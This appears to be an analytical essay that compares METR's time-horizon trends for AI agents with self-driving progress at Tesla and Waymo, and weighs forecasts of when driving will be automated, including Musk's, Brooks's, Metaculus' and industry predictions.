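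Running each task twice can test whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. If the rate within each task is constant, the share of three-hour tasks the agent completes both times equals its success rate on six-hour tasks, as in the example, where both are 39%. If the rate falls, the share completed both times is lower than the six-hour success rate. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. For five leading models in the older data, the results suggest a rising rate, but only under assumptions that the data can't confirm.

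Zhao's result concerns what causes the curve. Whatever the cause, the measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant rate predicts, so the one-minute estimate is probably optimistic.

### The reliability required and the "march of nines"

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave the best-known explanation of why driving has taken so long. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines". He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and that each additional nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes as much work as the one before.

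For 10-mile trips, a 99% success rate (two nines) means about 1,000 miles between failures, 99.9% means 10,000 and 99.99% means 100,000. Tesla's version 14.3 has just over two nines if every critical disengagement counts as a failure. Waymo has almost five nines if only police-reportable crashes count.

The argument is good at explaining how far driving still had to go after the first impressive demonstrations. But it doesn't explain a slower rate. If each nine takes the same work and a company does the same amount of work every year, failures become ten times rarer at regular intervals. That is exponential growth, just as in software. The time per nine is 3.3 times the doubling time:

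| Doubling time | Time for one more nine |
|---|---|
| 2.9 months (software since 2024) | 10 months |
| 6.5 months (software since 2019) | 21 months |
| 12 months (Tesla, critical disengagements) | 40 months |
| 20 months (Tesla, METR's estimate) | 66 months |

Ord made the same calculation for software, using a doubling time of seven months, and found that each additional nine of reliability would take about two years. This assumes that progress is equally fast at every level. METR's original study supports that assumption up to 80% reliability, because the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. No comparable data exist for 99.9%.

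Karpathy recalled that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, though he wasn't sure of the number. That would mean a doubling every six to nine months, much faster than METR's estimate for a later period. Either he overestimated the gain, he was measuring something easier than a whole drive, or progress later slowed.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make a computer do well on intelligence tests or at draughts than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find the older skills easy only because they don't notice how much work their brains are doing. Karpathy gives the example of a zebra, which can run after its mother minutes after birth without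 having learned to.

If Moravec was right, driving should be hard for the same reason that walking through a crowd is. The best support for this in METR's data is that agents operating a computer through its screen or browser had far shorter time horizons than agents doing software tasks. Inaccurate mouse clicks were involved in more than 75% of one set of failures on OSWorld, a test of this kind of computer use.

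However, these horizons were growing about as fast as those for software and were only about two years behind. Agents also did poorly on WebArena, a similar test that can give them a web page's structure as text, so poor vision can't be the whole problem. Moravec's paradox therefore explains a low starting point better than slow growth.

Driving systems also fail when perception is perfect, as PlanT 2.0 did when researchers changed familiar hazards in the CARLA simulator.

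Patel suggested that self-driving companies spent much of the past decade building basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models now provide from the start. Karpathy questioned how much of that ability companies get from these models without further work. Tesla's faster improvement since 2024 fits Patel's view, but it is weak evidence because it is a single large jump in one company's data.

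### Slow and costly feedback

Software developers can test a change almost immediately. METR runs each of its tasks six times per model. These roughly 1,000 runs could in theory take a day, but in practice they take one or two weeks. A self-driving system must drive twice as far to produce the same number of failures each time it becomes twice as reliable. Waymo would need about 75 million miles, or more than four months of driving by its whole fleet, to estimate its rate of police-reportable crashes to within 20%.

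METR's original study found that agents also struggled in environments without clear feedback loops. METR researcher David Rein said on the podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that METR measures software partly because computers can check the results automatically and because AI developers concentrate on it. AI may therefore be improving unusually fast at software, rather than unusually slowly at driving.

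This explanation works well for a system as reliable as Waymo's but less well for Tesla's slow years. Between 2022 and mid-2025, FSD still failed often enough that Tesla's customers produced a huge number of critical disengagements to study. Tesla may have lacked good information about each one, because when a driver takes over, there is no record of what the car would have done next.

Simulators make feedback easy to get, so faster progress on Bench2Drive would be expected if feedback were the main constraint. But Bench2Drive has only 44 types of hazard, all known in advance, which could also explain the faster progress. A clearer test would compare how quickly a company fixes faults that it can reproduce in simulation with how quickly it fixes similar faults that it can't.

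### Onboard computers, regulation and liability

A driving model has to react quickly while running on an onboard computer, which limits its size. Software agents have no such limit in METR's tests, because METR gave them enough computing power that adding more no longer improved their results. Patel raised the same contrast in his interview with Karpathy, who mostly agreed but expected digital agents to face some limits on speed once many people use them.

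This could slow improvement as well as lower performance. An AI company can move its agents to better computers every year, while a carmaker has to support millions of cars it has already sold. Tesla's recent record is consistent with this, since its largest gain came with version 14, which its older cars can't run, but the software changed at the same time. Running the same version on both generations of computer, or a smaller version where necessary, would show how much the hardware contributed.

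Regulation and liability delay driverless services. Waymo, for example, waited a long time for permission to expand in California. A company that removes the driver must also expect to answer for crashes it could previously blame on the driver. Even driver assistance carries legal risks. The Next Web reports that Tesla faces a certified class action over its advertising of FSD.

But regulation can't explain METR's doubling time for Tesla, because METR's data come from supervised drives, for which owners need no special permit. Rules can slow learning indirectly by keeping driverless cars out of new places, though a company can usually test there with a safety driver first. Regulation is therefore a good explanation for slow growth in rides or cities, but not for slow growth in miles between disengagements.

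### Whether the lag belongs to Tesla

METR's 20-month figure covers one company, whose progress has been uneven, and the data behind it stop just before the large gain that came with version 14. Version 13 brought a smaller gain. According to Electrek, Musk promised that it would go five to six times as far between disengagements as version 12.5, but the tracker showed only about a twofold improvement.

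Driving in general probably improves more slowly than software, but much of the sevenfold gap may be due to Tesla's data and the choice of period. Cruise's road record has a doubling time of 10 months and Waymo's 13, compared with 20 months for Tesla and 6.5 for software since 2019. Pony AI's doubling time is similar to software's, but the estimate is imprecise.

We lack evidence of a recent trend for Waymo. The distance between stops with remote help would be a better measure than the crash rate, but figures for two quarters are too few to show one.

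### Driving as a precedent for other automation

Karpathy thinks automation in other fields will follow the same pattern as driving. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself in 1986, and around 2014 he took a ride through Palo Alto in an early Waymo that went perfectly. More than a decade later, most people still need a driving licence. He argues that the gap between a demonstration and a product is large wherever failures do serious harm, including in much professional software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

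He also expects other kinds of automation to share less visible features of driverless taxis. People still help the cars, but now from remote centres, and the service can work technically for years before it makes money. Law, insurance and public acceptance also take time.

Patel replied that digital agents are cheaper to expand, because serving one more user takes some computing power, while serving one more taxi passenger may require another car. Karpathy accepted this and said that working with bits is "a million times easier" than working with anything that touches the physical world. He was also describing the agents of 2025, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure the longest time horizons. But his argument is mainly about reliability, and a long 50% horizon means only that an agent succeeds about half the time on long tasks.

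A stronger reply is that much digital work tolerates errors. A programmer can discard an agent's bad draft and ask for another, but nobody can undo a collision. But retries help less when an agent fails the same tasks every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that the AI model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, one attempt completes 50% of all the tasks and three attempts complete 62.5%. Three attempts would complete 87.5% if they were independent and every task had the same 50% chance of success.

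Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Automatic tests can do this for some code, but METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when such tests do. A user who can't check the result may not notice a failure until it has done harm.

GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks. If companies can tell in advance which tasks an agent handles reliably, they can limit it to those at first, as Waymo limited its operating domain. Driving is a poor guide to how soon agents will draft code that a test can check within seconds, but a better guide to how soon they will do work in which a single mistake takes effect immediately and is hard to reverse, such as moving money or changing a hospital's records.

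## From doubling times to dates: forecasts of automated driving

If Tesla keeps improving at its past rate, it would reach unsupervised driving between the end of 2026 and 2040, depending on the doubling time and the reliability required, but these dates apply only to Tesla's system. Waymo already carries passengers without a driver, yet its cars account for less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive. Covering most of those miles would take tens of millions of driverless cars, so car production may limit how quickly driving is automated once the software is good enough.

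### Extrapolating Tesla's record

Roth put Tesla's driver assistance at 1,950 miles per critical disengagement in June 2026. He proposed a threshold of about 48,000 miles for driving without supervision, based on how reliable he says Waymo was when it removed its safety drivers. The number of doublings between the two is:

log₂(48,000 / 1,950) ≈ 4.6

Multiplying the number of doublings needed by the doubling time gives the wait until a threshold is reached. The table uses doubling times of 20 months (from METR), 0.97 years (from Roth) and 4 months, which is roughly the doubling time for AI agents on software tasks since 2023. The lowest threshold comes from *Regulating TNCs* (2019), which reports that Waymo's test drivers in California took over once every 5,500 miles in 2017.

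| Threshold, miles | Doublings | At 20 months each | At 0.97 years each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 (Waymo's tests, 2017) | 1.5 | 2.5 years, late 2028 | 1.5 years, late 2027 | 0.5 years, end of 2026 |
| 12,000 (Waymo's tests, 2017–2019) | 2.6 | 4.4 years, late 2030 | 2.5 years, end of 2028 | 0.9 years, spring 2027 |
| 48,000 (Roth) | 4.6 | 7.7 years, early 2034 | 4.5 years, late 2030 | 1.5 years, end of 2027 |
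| 700,000 (Elluswamy, Tesla) | 8.5 | 14.1 years, 2040 | 8.2 years, 2034 | 2.8 years, spring 2029 |

The choice of threshold affects the forecast date as much as the doubling time does. At Roth's pace, moving from the lowest threshold to the highest delays the date by nearly seven years.

Roth cites no source for his threshold. He starts from 30,000 city miles between disengagements and divides by 0.62, the share of city driving in his data, to get 48,000 miles on all roads. This is correct only if the car never fails on highways. Using city miles alone avoids that assumption. Version 14.3 averaged 853 city miles between critical disengagements, so it would need 5.1 doublings to reach 30,000, about half a doubling more than Roth's calculation requires.

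He also compares different kinds of disengagement. Waymo's figure apparently covers all disengagements, and Tesla's only critical ones. A Tesla that averaged 48,000 miles between critical disengagements would probably still be less reliable than Waymo was.

A company can remove the driver sooner by choosing easier roads, so there is no fixed number of miles between critical disengagements that it must reach first. Tesla removed the safety monitor from some Austin rides when its volunteers elsewhere were averaging under 2,000 miles.

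Roth says that the 90% prediction interval of his trend spans about two orders of magnitude by 2032. His pace gives roughly 140,000 miles in mid-2032, so the interval would run from about 14,000 to 1.4 million miles. Tesla would still be far below Roth's threshold at the low end and would reach twice Elluswamy's threshold at the high end. Roth's optimistic and conservative dates, 2030 and 2033, are much closer together than this interval implies.

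He also expects Tesla to cross the threshold everywhere at once because the same software runs on all roads, but his projections contradict this. Although they assume the same rate of improvement in every state, they have Tesla crossing the threshold in Texas in 2030 or 2031 and in Oregon and California in about 2033 to 2035. His earliest dates, 2027 to 2029, are for states such as Nevada where volunteers had recorded no critical disengagements, perhaps only because they had driven too little there.

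### Four milestones

"Automated driving" can mean that cars operate without a human driver in one city, in most cities, on most ride-hailing trips or for most miles traveled. Waymo reached the first milestone in 2020, and each later one depends more on the size of the service.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, uses a convenient test of automated driving, which is whether driverless taxis operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities. Waymo went from 10 cities to about 15 between March and September 2026. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach 50 in early 2028.

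Miles give a better idea of the distance still to go. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo drives about 200 million driverless miles a year, not counting its newest markets. Americans drive roughly three trillion. Half of that is 7,500 times Waymo's total:

log₂(1.5 trillion / 200 million) ≈ 12.9 doublings

Waymo's Californian miles almost doubled in the year to September 2026. At one doubling a year, its cars would cover half of the three trillion miles driven in America each year by about 2039. At 20 months per doubling, the recent pace of its Californian rides, they would reach half in about 2047. Matching all three trillion would take one more doubling.

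Ride-hailing is a much smaller target. *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing* (2026) puts it at a single-digit percentage of all traffic, with a higher share in the centres of large cities. If ride-hailing is 1% to 9% of national miles, half of ride-hailing is 15 to 135 billion miles a year, which is six to nine doublings from Waymo's current total.

| Milestone | Position in 2026 | Doublings left | Date at the stated pace |
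|---|---|---|---|
| No driver in one city | Reached in 2020 | 0 | – |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities | About 15 cities | 1.7, in cities | Early 2028, at 10 months each |
| Half of ride-hailing miles | Up to about 0.7% | 6 to 9, in miles | 2032 to 2035, at one year each |
| Half of all miles | About 0.007% | 13, in miles | 2039, at one year each |

The last two dates assume that Waymo is the only driverless operator and that total demand stays constant. Competitors would make both dates earlier. Cheap rides could delay the third date by enlarging the ride-hailing market. The fourth is harder to interpret because Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. A taxi fleet at that rate would have to drive almost twice as far as private cars to carry the same people, which adds nearly one more doubling.

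### Vehicle supply and fleet turnover

A company can copy software to a million cars overnight, but it has to build the cars first. Waymo's cars each drive about 55,000 miles a year. At that rate, Waymo would need about 27 million cars to drive half of all American miles. It had about 3,800 in September 2026.

Tesla could avoid part of this problem because it has already sold the cars. Roth argues that the roughly 1.5 million Teslas in North America with the newer onboard computer would need only a software update to drive unsupervised. Brooks's figures imply that the United States has about 260 million cars, each averaging about 11,500 miles a year. If all those Teslas drove themselves on every trip, they would cover about 17 billion miles a year, or 0.6% of the national total.

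Such an update would immediately equal more than six doublings of Waymo's current mileage. Growth would then depend on sales. Tesla sells about 1.8 million cars a year worldwide, so even if it sold them all in the United States, it would need 72 years to supply half of the country's cars. Most miles can become driverless within a few decades only if other carmakers also sell such vehicles or taxis replace many private cars.

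Cars also stay on the road for a long time. Their average age today is about 12 years. If every car lasted the same number of years, that would mean a life of about 24 years, and replacing half the fleet would take about 12. If owners instead scrapped the same share of cars each year regardless of age, replacing half would take about eight years. So half the fleet would be driverless 8 to 12 years after every new car could drive itself. Half of all miles would be driverless somewhat sooner, because people tend to drive newer cars more.

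A 2019 forecast by Todd Litman has about the same delay. According to *Automated Taxi Booking Operations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), he expected half of new vehicles to be autonomous around 2040 and half of all vehicles around 2050. Taxis can shorten the delay because a Waymo taxi drives almost five times as far in a year as an average car, although it drives many of those miles without passengers.

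### Trucks and driving jobs

Driverless trucks could cover many miles with fewer vehicles than private cars would need. Highways have no pedestrians or traffic lights, but trucks are heavy and fast, so a single mistake can kill several people. The industry experts surveyed in McKinsey's *Where to next?* expected fully autonomous trucking to become viable in 2032, a year later than in the previous survey. If trucks drove themselves only on highways, people would still handle local collection and delivery.

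Early forecasts of lost driving jobs tended to assume that all vehicles would be automated at the same time. *Understanding consumer demand for new transport technologies and services* (2019) cites a 2015 estimate that 3.28 million Australians had jobs involving driving. The organisation that made it considered what would happen if every vehicle became autonomous within 20 years. But the figure seems to include people who drive as part of another job, such as nurses who visit patients at home, and they would still have work if their cars drove themselves. In the United States, people feared in 2018 that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear, as Brooks recalled in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022).

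The direct effect on jobs is still small. If each of Waymo's 3,800 cars replaced three full-time drivers, about 11,400 jobs would be lost. Driverless taxis also create some work. Waymo needs people to clean the cars and plug them in, and Brooks describes an app through which it pays people around $20 to deal with minor problems, such as a door that a passenger left open.

Data on drivers' pay don't show a collapse either. Gridwise compared human-driven ride-hailing in five American cities that have driverless taxis with the rest of the country. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the ride-hailing companies' fee rate fell by 17.6% in those cities and rose by 6.9% nationwide. Bonus pay per trip rose by 186% in those cities and by 41% nationwide. Ride-hailing companies may be competing harder for drivers or passengers, but Gridwise says it can't separate the effect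 of driverless taxis from other changes. The number of trips could also have fallen while pay per trip rose.

### Musk's dates and the industry's promises

Elon Musk has been giving dates for self-driving Teslas since 2013. Of 32 predictions due by the end of 2025, 28 failed, three came partly true and one came true. The one that came true was fulfilled in June 2025, when a car drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to its buyer. One that came partly true was about the Austin taxi service, which opened in the promised month but with an employee on board.

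In 2015 and 2016, Musk usually put full autonomy two or three years away. Each year from 2019 to 2023, he expected it, or something close to it, by the end of that year, and he was wrong all five times.

In May 2017, Musk said that a car that worked 99.9% of the time would not be safe enough to sleep in, but he still expected people to be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. In April 2019, he predicted more than a million driverless Teslas on the road in 2020. In April 2025, he predicted "millions" of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of 2026. By the end of September 2026, Tesla's taxi service had driven fewer than two million unsupervised miles in total.

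Other companies were also too optimistic. In 2016, for example, Ford announced that it expected to have fully automated cars in commercial ride services in 2021. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that major executives made by 2017. Eighteen of them had fallen due by the end of 2025, some up to seven years earlier, and by his count none had come true.

Analysts made even larger claims about how quickly people would switch to driverless cars. Electric Cars Report's *Driverless Electric Vehicles Will Dominate Roads by 2030* (2017) describes a forecast by the research group RethinkX that on-demand driverless cars would provide 95% of American passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval. METRO Magazine reported a forecast by the consultancy BCG that shared, self-driving electric cars would cover a quarter of American miles by 2030. Reaching BCG's forecast from Waymo's 2026 mileage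 would require almost 12 doublings by the end of 2030, or one every four to five months.

### Brooks's record

Brooks published his own predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

| Event in the United States | Brooks's date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limited hours | Not before 2021 | Waymo opened a limited service in Arizona in 2020 |
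| The same in 10 major cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | Not before 2025 | Waymo reached 10 cities in early 2026, but without the dual use |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | About 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis in a major city that stop wherever passengers want | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers something close to this in San Francisco |
| A major city reserves a district for driverless cars | Between 2027 and 2031 | Not yet |
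| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village and Cambridgeport | Not before 2035 | Not yet |

These dates have held up much better than Musk's, but they were easier to get right. A "not before" prediction fails only if the event happens early, so slow progress cannot make it wrong. Brooks's record is good evidence that the optimists of 2018 were wrong, but weaker evidence that he can predict when something will happen. The one row with a latest date is a stronger test, but its deadline is not until 2031.

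His clearest miss is his prediction about driverless taxis that stop wherever passengers want. By January 2025, he had acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like what he had predicted, eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count it as a full miss because remote workers sometimes help the cars and because the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

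The second reason is fair, since Brooks used the service two dozen times in 2025 and says it rarely dropped him at his door. The first is less convincing, since a forecaster who adds conditions after the event can avoid almost any miss. Brooks says that Level 4 does not allow remote help, but SAE International's definition does.

In January 2026, Brooks noted that Waymo planned to double its number of cities that year and would then have to quintuple it in 2027 to reach the 50 cities that would prove him wrong. Waymo has since grown faster than planned, so it would need to slightly more than triple its September total. In his newer predictions, which run to the end of 2035, Brooks says that Waymo and Zoox will be the only American companies that matter, and that whether they make money will depend on their rate of human intervention.

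### Recent expert and crowd forecasts

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has several relevant questions. Their wording matters because "access", "available" and "sold" describe very different amounts of automation.

Metaculus' *When will 5%, 10%, and 20% of the US population have access* (2024) is about access "to L4 or L5 self-driving". In a late-2025 copy of a related question by the users johnnycaffeine and skmmcj (2024), the median forecasts were October 2028 for 5%, December 2030 for 10% and May 2034 for 20%. These forecasts are weak evidence because only 12 people had made them, and because Waymo then operated in about a third as many cities as it did by September 2026. The answer also depends on whether people count as having "access" when their local fleet is so small that a car is rarely free.

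Another question, Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed*, asks when each level will be "developed and commercially available". In an old copy of the question, the median forecast for what appears to be Level 5 was June 2030, from 193 forecasters. They gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by October 2026. It did not, since even Waymo's cars still operate within limits.

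Metaculus' *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US* is about when half of those cars will be "fully autonomous". When the question closed at the start of 2020, the median forecast was December 2031, and the middle half ran from December 2027 to February 2037. The median now looks far too early, because a new car model normally takes three to five years to develop, and by November 2026 Tesla had only just begun selling its Cybercab to "select" customers, according to a news report cited in *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026).

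Industry experts have also moved their dates back. McKinsey surveyed 91 decision-makers in January 2025, according to Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly*. Respondents expected driverless taxis at large scale worldwide in 2030, a year later than in the 2023 survey. The expected date for tests of driverless private cars in cities moved from 2030 to 2032, so the expected wait for those tests was about seven years in both surveys.

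The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles 2025* (2025) forecasts large numbers of driverless taxis in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. If Waymo kept adding cities at its 2026 pace, it alone would operate in more than 40 cities by early 2028, although many of its fleets might not count as large.

Goldman Sachs' *Partially autonomous cars forecast to comprise 10 percent of new vehicle sales* forecasts a much larger fleet, with a few million driverless taxis worldwide by 2030. To reach 2 million by itself, Waymo would have to double its fleet nine times by the end of that year, or about every six months. Between February and September 2026, its fleet grew at a rate that would double it in about 20 months. Chinese companies could supply many of the cars, but Goldman Sachs acknowledges that adoption had already been slower than it forecast in 2022.

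### A model that puts driverless taxis in 2081

Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, estimates dates from engineering assumptions instead of past trends. Perrone runs an autonomous-vehicle company and describes the results as rough estimates. His formula for the wait from 2024 is:

total years = max(0.7 × R, C) + 0.3 × R + Q + P

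C is the time until onboard computers are fast enough, and R is the time needed to find and fix enough faults. Perrone assumes 70% of this testing can happen while computers are still improving. Q is a final test without failures, and P is the time for production and regulatory approval. "Broad adoption" means service across nearly the whole intended domain, with little or no remote help.

| Vehicle | C | R | Q | P | Broad adoption |
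|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and industrial vehicles | 0 years | 2 years | 0.2 years | 2.5 years | 2029 |
| Delivery vans | 0 | 5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2032 |
| Private cars | 34 | 10 | 0.8 | 5 | 2067 |
| Driverless taxis | 21 | 51 | 0.8 | 5 | 2081 |
| Highway trucks | 0 | 224 | 0.3 | 5 | 2253 |

Perrone also forecasts full revenue service in 2051 for taxis and 2138 for trucks. Waymo was already charging passengers when he wrote, but he doesn't count its service because it relied on remote help and covered a narrow domain.

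The estimate for C assumes that planning becomes twice as hard with each additional road user nearby, and that a taxi must handle 55 of them every tenth of a second. Even after large reductions for practical shortcuts, this requires 340 times the computing power that Perrone says cars had in 2024. He assumes that this power doubles every 2.5 years, so each extra road user adds 2.5 years to the wait. With 45 road users instead of 55, the 21-year wait for taxis disappears. Learned planners also don't search every combination of movements, and Waymo already operates with the computers its cars carry.

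For R, Perrone uses a formula in which failures become rarer as test miles accumulate:

test miles = (α × s / target)^(1/β)

Here α sets the starting failure rate, at 0.0001, and s is the average number of deaths in a fatal crash. The target is one death per 100 million miles. The exponent β, which Perrone assumes is 0.4, sets how quickly testing reduces failures. He then scales the miles by the difficulty of the operating domain and divides by a billion real and simulated test miles a year.

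For trucks, Perrone sets s at 5, which multiplies the test miles by 56 compared with a vehicle whose fatal crashes kill one person. Raising β to 0.5, the top of the range he considers plausible, cuts the testing time from 224 years to one and moves the forecast for broad adoption from 2253 to 2030. He didn't estimate β from any company's failures, so we can't use the model to judge which date is more likely.

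The assumed number of test miles per year also matters. Apple's Gigaflow simulator would cover the 51 billion miles the model requires for taxis in less than a year and a half instead of 51 years. Perrone's formula gives simulated and real miles equal weight, so it would give this result even if the simulator left out the situations in which the cars fail.
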